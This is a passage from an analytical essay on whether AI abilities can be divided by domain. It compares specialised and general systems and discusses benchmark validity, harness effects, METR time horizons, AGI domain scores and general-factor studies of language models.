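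Some evidence supports the part of Soares's claim about adaptability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, that might come before success at long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and the two scores could rise together because newer models are better at both. It also concerns only ability, and a system that can work around a broken program when asked may still be willing to stop on request.

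The disagreement about wanting may not matter much to whether capability can be divided by task, because a system that can overcome every obstacle in a six-month project has that ability whether the project is a vaccine or an attack.

### Predictors and agents

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that there will be powerful agents but thinks they will get most of their intelligence from something that isn't an agent. Developers use most of the computation for a language model to teach it to continue text. Barak says the result is a generic problem-solver without goals, which can add intelligence to an agent as a forklift adds strength to its driver.

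His view rests on the inference that, if intelligence grows with training computation, most of it will come from whichever kind of training uses computation most efficiently. Training on stored text is efficient because the model doesn't have to wait for anything to happen. A system that had to wait one second for the result of each of a trillion actions would need about 32,000 years. A million copies in a simulation could finish in under twelve days, but nobody can run a million copies of a real market.

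So the inference is weakest where simulations are good, as in games and much of programming. It will also weaken if developers spend a growing share of computation on training models to act. And the predictor may plan more than the comparison with a forklift suggests. Branwen writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that he considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 had learned to imitate agents purely by predicting text.

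Barak divides the work between predicting and acting, not by domain. The predictor, his "forklift", still covers chemistry, finance and politics. If he is right, an agent could be a small addition to a general predictor, which would make the agent easier to build but the combined system no narrower.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend specialisation on other grounds. They question whether humans are truly general, and argue that artificial general intelligence is the wrong concept for describing where AI is going. If humans aren't truly general, nothing they have achieved required full generality. This usefully corrects some loose talk about generality, but it doesn't make ambitious systems safe, because human politicians and military leaders have gained a great deal of power with whatever breadth humans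 have.

### Specialised and general systems on the same tasks

Several tasks now have results from both specialised and general systems. Developers adapted the specialised systems in this table to a subject or a contest, while the general systems are models that also do many other things.

| Task | Specialised system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 points (2024) | OpenAI and Google models: 35 of 42 points each (2025) |
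| Problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics | o1-ioi: 213 of 600 points | o3: 396 of 600 points |
| Questions about companies' financial reports (ConvFinQA) | BloombergGPT: 43% (2023) | GPT-4: 76% (2023) |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% (2023) | GPT-4 with elaborate prompting: 90.2% (2023) |

The general system scored higher in every row, but none of the comparisons is clean.

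Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. Yudkowsky had made a similar guess in 2021, that a mathematician built on something like GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. People translated the problems into the formal language by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. Together with a separate program for geometry, it finished one point short of a gold medal.

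A year later, on new problems, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five problems out of six, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. Google had given its general model some specialised preparation, with extra training in mathematics and a collection of good solutions to learn from. That same summer Harmonic, a formal mathematics company, announced that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the six, with computer-checked proofs. The general models had roughly caught up with the specialised approach.

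In programming, OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics by training its general model o1 further on code and adding a hand-made contest strategy. The system generated thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones and submitted up to fifty. It did about as well as the median human contestant. OpenAI later tried o3, a newer general model, on the same problems without the hand-made strategy. That model scored above the threshold for a gold medal, partly because it had learned to write simple, slow programs and check its faster answers against them. With 10,000 submissions per problem, however, o1-ioi also passed that threshold, so it could find many of the right answers but was bad at choosing which ones to submit.

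The finance and medicine results don't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of size. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text, and almost certainly used far less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4. BloombergGPT still kept a small lead at one task, picking out the names of people and organisations. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by adapting a general model to medicine, so the medicine row compares two general models with different preparation.

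Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is far stronger than any human. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament between general language models on Google's Kaggle platform in August 2025, but the games included blunders that a decent club player would have avoided. General models have improved at many things since then, and the gap with Stockfish may have narrowed. A general model that can use software also has the easier option of running Stockfish.

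Specialised systems have also led in predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 won the field's main competition by a wide margin in 2020, and many of the leading entries in 2024 still built on AlphaFold. Yudkowsky said that in 2008 he would have told people a superintelligence could solve this problem, but he couldn't have predicted that a system with so little general ability would solve it. This should lower our confidence in intuitions, including his, about what hard problems require.

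### What explains the pattern

Plentiful data helps explain why specialised systems can succeed, but not why they sometimes lose to general ones. Chess programs can generate a practically unlimited number of games, and AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. But the general model did better than the specialised one at coding, even though programmers have also written a huge amount of code.

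How easy it is to check success doesn't determine whether specialised or general systems do best at a task. A computer can immediately check who has won a chess game, whether a program passes its tests and whether a formal proof is valid, but specialised systems dominate only in chess. Easy checks let developers train any system by trial and error, and developers have used them to improve general models too.

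The breadth of knowledge an objective requires is a better guide than its difficulty to whether it needs general capability. A chess position contains everything a player needs apart from the rules and some skill. AlphaFold works mostly from a protein's amino acid sequence and some related sequences. A competitive programming problem, by contrast, is presented as a story in ordinary language, and the contestant has to recognise which of many methods applies. A medical question can involve a drug's side effects, a patient's age and a test's reliability. General text contains much that helps with questions like these, but little that helps a system find the best move in a new chess position.

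But with only six tasks, it's easy to find an explanation that fits after seeing the results. The models' age and size could also explain part of the pattern, since OpenAI developed o3 after o1-ioi, and GPT-4 was a much bigger investment than BloombergGPT. A fairer test would use the same amount of computation to train two models, one only for finance and one on everything, then compare them on the same questions.

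### Cheaper is not the same as necessary

When a general system beats a specialized one, the result shows that general capability is enough for the task. To prove that the task requires general capability, someone would have to show that no limited system could do it. BloombergGPT's loss to GPT-4 doesn't show this, because people may simply have decided that a better finance model wasn't worth the money.

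A general model can beat a narrow one on price alone, because its cost is spread across many uses. Suppose the finance industry's share of a general model is $20 million, while an equally good model that only did finance would cost $200 million. Banks would buy the general model, and nobody would build the narrow one. The absence of a narrow model would not show that finance requires broad knowledge of the world.

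This matters for policy because a government could change the prices by requiring expensive safeguards for general models or paying for narrow ones in areas such as medicine. Developers might then build narrow systems that the market alone would never produce. That wouldn't help with tasks that require breadth. To identify those tasks, researchers would have to make serious, well-funded attempts with narrow systems and see whether the attempts kept failing until someone added knowledge from outside the domain.

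AlphaFold is also limited evidence that hard objectives can be achieved without general capability, because predicting the shape of a protein is only one step towards a medicine. People still decide which disease to work on, which protein matters and what to do when a trial goes badly. Ngo mentioned that humans might fill the gaps in less general systems and help them achieve much more, and drug development already works somewhat like this. An objective can therefore require general capability that people, rather than the AI system, provide. However, waiting for people causes delays here too.

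The contests also leave out a large part of what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In every row of the table, someone else had already written the question, and there was an agreed way to mark the answer. A company that is losing customers might not know whether the cause is its price, its product or a rumour, and it may have to act before it finds out. If narrow systems and a few people can handle such problems about as well as a general agent, that will be much stronger evidence for Ngo's optimism than any medal in mathematics.

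## Measuring one system's abilities domain by domain

A company that wants to sell a system for one job and be confident that it can't do another has to measure both abilities. Researchers usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A row of benchmark scores is an imperfect capability profile, because each score also depends on which tasks the researchers chose, whether the system had seen them before and what equipment it had.

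### Which tasks, in which form

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how well it does on one benchmark, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children. A benchmark score can be a poor guide to that ability. The answer key may contain mistakes, companies may publish only flattering results, and the training data may have included the questions, a problem called contamination. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift a model's score considerably, which wouldn't happen if the score measured only arithmetic.

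Kearns thinks combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate than any one of them. This should work for mistakes in the answer keys, which vary from one benchmark to the next. It helps much less with contamination, which raises every score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems but has memorised a fifth of the questions on every benchmark. It will score $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 60 = 68\%$ on each, and averaging a hundred such benchmarks still gives 68%. A better check is to reword the questions or write similar new ones, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) recommend in *A Definition of AGI*.

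The form of a task can matter as much as its content. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests for language models. On one set of pattern puzzles written as text, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 when the models chose from eight answers (56% against 54%) but much lower when they wrote their own (38.5% against 60.5%).

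In another of these tests, the model searches a grid of boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the grid as an image and 0.99 when the image came with a text description that added no new information. Its main difficulty was therefore reading the picture, though someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that it was bad at keeping track of a search. The test also needed repeating, because Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version but varied so much over three identical runs that a single run would have been a poor measure of its ability.

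### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human player. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with one harness and 99.9% with another. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.)

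With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when the history gets too long. ARC Prize tried both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
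|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the other. Astra did better with no reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and a poor memory. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

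OpenAI had already found this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol seemed to think about each game from scratch after every move. The official harness was discarding Sol's reasoning and, once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but it uses these settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's results for Astra also support this finding.

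Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from a different harness than Sol's. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize reports both results because they are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal equipment, so models can be compared fairly. The Provider Adapter harness, which adds only memory, comes closer to showing what Astra can do when well equipped, and that is what a capability profile should record. In a further experiment, Astra could also write and run its own code, and it built a maze solver for one game and a program to predict the movements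 of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no similar tools.

A developer who relied on Astra's 17.5% score at low reasoning might have described it as poor at learning unfamiliar games. A customer who then changed the memory settings would have had a system that scored 98%. Passing a test shows that a system has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester hadn't found the right setup. It is therefore much harder to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has a useful one.

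### Task length as a yardstick

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so METR measures tasks by how long they take human experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

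METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Before testing a model, it uses a small practice set to choose a harness that suits the model and to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each of the real tasks and checks whether it cheated or ran out of budget. Finally, it fits a curve of roughly this form:

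$$P = \sigma\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's horizon (the value of $t$ at which $P$ is one half), $\beta$ measures how quickly $P$ falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped curve.

On METR's tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work.

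The horizon also averages over results that vary a good deal within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer couldn't tell from the horizon alone which of these groups a new task would fall into.

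METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who attempt them are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

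METR is also running out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, and combining results from this set with older estimates for the earliest models still gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To measure stronger models, METR will need tasks that take people several days or weeks, and testing those on humans is slow and expensive.

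### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the idea to nine existing benchmarks. For some of these, METR had only a model's overall score, so it assumed $\beta$ was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, which makes the estimates rough. METR also had to guess some of the human times, and for one mathematics benchmark a researcher timed himself.

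| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

If computer use is fifty times behind software and both horizons double every four months, then computer use is $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings behind, or just under two years. METR also gives a lag of about two years. If the rates stay equal, computer use will always be fifty times behind, even after its horizon has grown from two minutes to two weeks. An ability can therefore reach a dangerous level while another stays far ahead of it. Self-driving's horizon grows more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. That is an increase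 of about half each year, compared with an eightfold increase for a four-month doubling time, so that gap was widening.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may also help explain the low figure for computer use. OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes about 75% of failures to them. METR doubts that clicking explains everything, because models also did badly on a benchmark where they could read a web page's code. But if a system plans well and is held back by inaccurate clicking, better tools could make it much more capable very quickly.

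The time a task takes people doesn't always predict how difficult it is for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure reflects the formula more than the model's ability. Most questions concern a few moments, so a longer video doesn't require many more steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, similarly points out that models can quickly find information in documents that would take people days to read.

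METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Its nine benchmarks include almost nothing on management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. They also don't cover winning allies or running a long campaign against a rival. The results are good evidence that horizons differ between domains, but we can't use them to estimate how far a system is from the strategic abilities in the argument about takeover.

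### Ten domains of human thought

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence in terms of human minds instead of work, as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide it into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total. The scores below are percentages of the full marks in each domain.

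| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories means that it couldn't, for example, recall yesterday's conversation or keep using a procedure it learned last week. Developers often get around this by putting a whole project into the text the model reads each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they give a brittle illusion of generality. This is a fair complaint if the question is whether AI systems think the way people do, but a system that can finish a job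 with a workaround is still able to do that job.

The definition lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so testers can use the best current tests and avoid ones that have leaked, but they can also disagree about what score a system deserves. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to testing each system only once and to giving every domain the same weight. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory gets nine points from those two domains, however badly its lack of memory affects everything else it does.

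The ten domains don't include hacking or persuasion. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" separately and say that such systems could arrive before AGI, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't measure how close it was to being dangerous. The scale also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so a model gets the same 100% for good school mathematics as for solving research problems.

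### What an average hides

Imagine a system that scores 100 in five domains and 0 in the other five, and another that scores 50 in all ten. Their arithmetic means are equal:

$$\frac{5 \times 100 + 5 \times 0}{10} = 50 = \frac{10 \times 50}{10}$$

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For the uneven system this is $(100^5 \times 0^5)^{1/10} = 0$, because a single zero makes the product zero. For the even system it is $(50^{10})^{1/10} = 50$.

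| Summary | Five at 100, five at 0 | Ten at 50 | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | How much separate work could the system take over? |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | How well might it do a job that draws on all ten? |
| Lowest score | 0 | 50 | How bad is its weakest ability? |
| Highest score | 100 | 50 | Could it supply one skill that somebody lacks? |

A firm with ten unrelated, equally valuable kinds of job could give the uneven system five of them and hire people for the rest. The arithmetic mean of the system's scores suits this firm if each score is the share of jobs the system gets right. But it is the wrong measure for a job that needs every ability at once, because being excellent at mathematics won't help a system that can't remember what it is working on.

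Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore argues for giving more weight to weaknesses. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the $s_i$ are the domain scores. At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean, it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and lower values punish weaknesses more. Fourati averages the results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

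These strict measures are very sensitive to scores near zero. If the uneven system improved from 0 to 1 in its five weak domains, its arithmetic mean would rise from 50 to 50.5, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 10. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scores zero on memory. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score to keep the mean from becoming zero. Replacing them with a hundredth would give about 39. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between these replacements, so the 16 depends mostly on an arbitrary setting.

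We can't tell how dangerous a system is from any average over all ten domains. Suppose a cyber-attack needs only two abilities, and the uneven system is strong in both. It has the abilities the attack requires, while the even system may not. Yet the geometric mean ranks the uneven system at the bottom because of a zero in a domain such as music or vision, which may make no difference to the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, and Fourati also accepts that no single number is enough.

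### Rating the tasks

A total for one benchmark has the same weakness as a total for ten domains. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on a mathematics contest. Readers can't tell from that average which problems the model will solve, even if they know that one is very easy and another very hard. Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every question before any model's results on it are considered.

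Eleven of the 18 scales concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning with quantities. Written rules with sample questions describe each level. A language model used these rules to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's.

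The last two scales measure features of a question that can change a system's score without changing the ability the question needs. One measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other measures its volume, or how much work it involves. A system that gets a single addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though each addition is equally easy. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. On a test with four options per question, a system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average.

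To profile a model, researchers run it on the rated questions, plot how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises, and read an ability level off each curve. Because the levels come from the questions' demands, they don't depend on which other models took the test. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models and found that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. Some have too few easy or hard questions for the ability they are supposed to test, and many also require other abilities.

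They also found that different ways of improving a model affected different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length improved in logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, understanding other people.

The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that work directly from the text, especially on new kinds of task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) describe using them to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model answers. This is close to what a developer would need in order to say that a system can do one job and not another. But the questions come from existing benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge are a narrow kind of test. Nobody has shown that a profile built from short questions can predict whether a system could run a company or an attack for six months. The scales have no upper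 limit, but the rules group everything from level 5 upwards together, so the scales may not separate the strongest models well.

### How uneven the strongest models are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test. These results have no common scale, and the two cybersecurity scores differ by more than 50 points, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of domain. Its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't comparable with any of them, because it measures Astra's efficiency relative to people's.

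Results from the three methods that would allow a comparison don't yet cover the newest models. In early September 2026, METR's latest addition was the early version of Claude Mythos Preview from May. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. We therefore know much less about how uneven Astra's abilities are than about how well it does on particular tests.

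Comparing models on the same test with the same harness is safer, and shows that some weaknesses have shrunk quickly. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With the better harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI for longer. On ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%, a smaller improvement.

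Computer use has probably also improved a great deal. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, where people score about 73% on tasks that typically take them two minutes. Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3% on a test of operating a computer suggests that much of this gap has closed, though the two figures may come from different tasks. The score also doesn't show that computer use has caught up with software in METR's sense, because a system could be excellent at two-minute tasks and still fail at two-day ones.

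Whether profiles as a whole are becoming more even depends partly on the measure. GPT-5's profile was more even than GPT-4's in that the number of domains at zero fell from four to one, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, roughly halved relative to the average score. But the standard deviation itself rose from about 27 to 31, and the gap between the best and worst domains grew from 80 points to 100.

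For assessing harm, the disappearance of zero scores matters more than how much scores vary across domains, because the lack of an ability protects people only until the system gains it.

The choice of benchmarks makes the overall trend harder to judge. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that every model already passes, so benchmarks tend to start with low scores that rise over time. METR suspects that researchers may also favour domains where they expect progress soon, which would make improvement look faster and more general than it is. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is already considering how to test open-ended invention, which would have neither.

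## Whether abilities rise together across models

GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested and did worse in none. In larger comparisons, too, a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Scores can rise together for several reasons, and only some of them would stop a developer from building a system that is excellent at coding but hopeless at chemistry.

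### One number behind many scores

Psychologists noticed the pattern in people first. Someone with a large vocabulary also tends to have a good memory and to be good at spatial puzzles. A simple way to describe this is to assume that each person has some amount of a general ability, which nobody can observe directly and which every test measures imperfectly. For AI models, this latent factor model is

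$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, and $g_i$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_j$ says how strongly scores on the test depend on general ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a special skill or a mistake in the answer key.

Researchers usually standardise general ability and the scores on each test, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the test and general ability. Its square is the share of the test's variance (the spread of scores among models) that general ability accounts for. With a loading of 0.81, that share is $0.81^2 \approx 66\%$. A model one standard deviation above average in general ability should score about 0.81 standard deviations above average on that test, though other factors typically shift the score by about 0.59 standard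 deviations in either direction.

Researchers see only the scores, so they have to infer the underlying factors from the correlations. If two tests have only general ability in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for chemistry imply correlations of 0.72 between coding and mathematics, 0.63 between coding and chemistry, and 0.56 between mathematics and chemistry. If coding and mathematics correlate at 0.95 instead, they probably share something that chemistry lacks, and the statistical model needs another factor. To avoid mistaking noise for a factor, researchers often generate random data of the same size and keep only the factors that explain more variance than their counterparts in the random data.

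A strong general factor doesn't mean that the models are capable. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. A group of weak models would have a strong general factor if the models that did relatively well at arithmetic also did relatively well at everything else.

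### From three factors to one

The earliest studies are now mostly of historical interest because they cover models that developers replaced long ago. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained the scores better than one, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting the next word. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so these factors also tended to rise together.

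Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change which improves one ability might impair another. The evidence is weak, because 29 models is a small sample and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. But a second statistical method, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

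In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample, starting with 3,862 models from a public website and removing near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning had an average correlation of 0.73. They had expected to find a general ability and four narrower ones, but that statistical model didn't work. They settled on one with a general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81, and a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people.

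Test scores may correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because models are easier to test. Models don't get tired or bored, and some of the tests had more than a thousand questions, which reduces the effect of luck. Ilić and Gignac found that the average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. They also acknowledge that their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test and did not measure spatial ability.

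More recent studies find a single factor too. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models on 67 sets of tasks in six domains, including storytelling, humour and science, and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the domain scores. On five tasks that people also attempted, creativity was less specialised in the models than in the people. The models still had different strengths, and some ranked higher at creative writing than at coming up with scientific ideas.

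That 81.5% may owe something to averaging. Each of the six domain scores combines about eleven sets of tasks. If $n$ tests all have the loading $\lambda$, and have nothing in common except general ability, general ability accounts for the following share of the variance in their average:

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda^2)/n}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 11$, this comes to 79%, even though general ability accounts for only 25% of the variance in any single test. A domain score can therefore look mostly general even when the individual tasks in it aren't.

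Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers calculate them in different ways. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish. In their abstract, one factor explains 95% of the variance, while in their results section the first principal component explains 75%. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It resembles a factor, but the method doesn't separately account for errors specific to one test. Across studies, one dimension is much larger than the rest, and this matters more than the exact percentage.

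### Predicting scores with the common factor

A common factor is more than a summary if it can predict results that researchers haven't yet seen. Kearns describes an attempt by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, which they called observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation that went into training it. Ruan and colleagues put a step in between. Computation first produces a small set of capabilities, and these then determine the scores:

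$$s_i \approx t_f \log c_i + v_f, \qquad b_i \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} s_i + \alpha)$$

Here $c_i$ is the computation used to train model $i$, $s_i$ is its list of capabilities, and $b_i$ is its score on a benchmark. The numbers $t_f$ and $v_f$ are specific to a family of models from one developer, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are specific to the benchmark, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. One developer may get much more capability than another from the same computation. But if two models have the same capabilities, the formula predicts the same score for both.

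Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 77 models from seven benchmarks. Three components captured 96.7% of the variance in scores, and the first, a dimension common to the benchmarks, captured about 80% by itself. They fitted a formula for performance on harder tasks using only the weaker models, then used it to predict how the stronger ones would do. The predictions were more accurate than those based on training compute or model size alone, so the common dimension held some information about tasks outside the original seven benchmarks.

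The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to show what score a model with a given index value should get. The curves fit well, which suggests that the benchmarks have a lot in common. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

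These correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 18, those who know more French will also know more chemistry, because older pupils have had more lessons in both. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation will be much weaker. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data. Some of its benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model would score higher than a 2019 one on almost any test.

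A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Take two tests on which a model's score is its general ability plus an unrelated remainder with a variance of 1. If general ability has variance $v$ among the models in the sample, the correlation between the tests is

$$r = \frac{v}{v+1}$$

| Models in the sample | $v$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Several generations | 9 | 0.9 |
| A few years | 1 | 0.5 |
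| This year's best | 0.25 | 0.2 |

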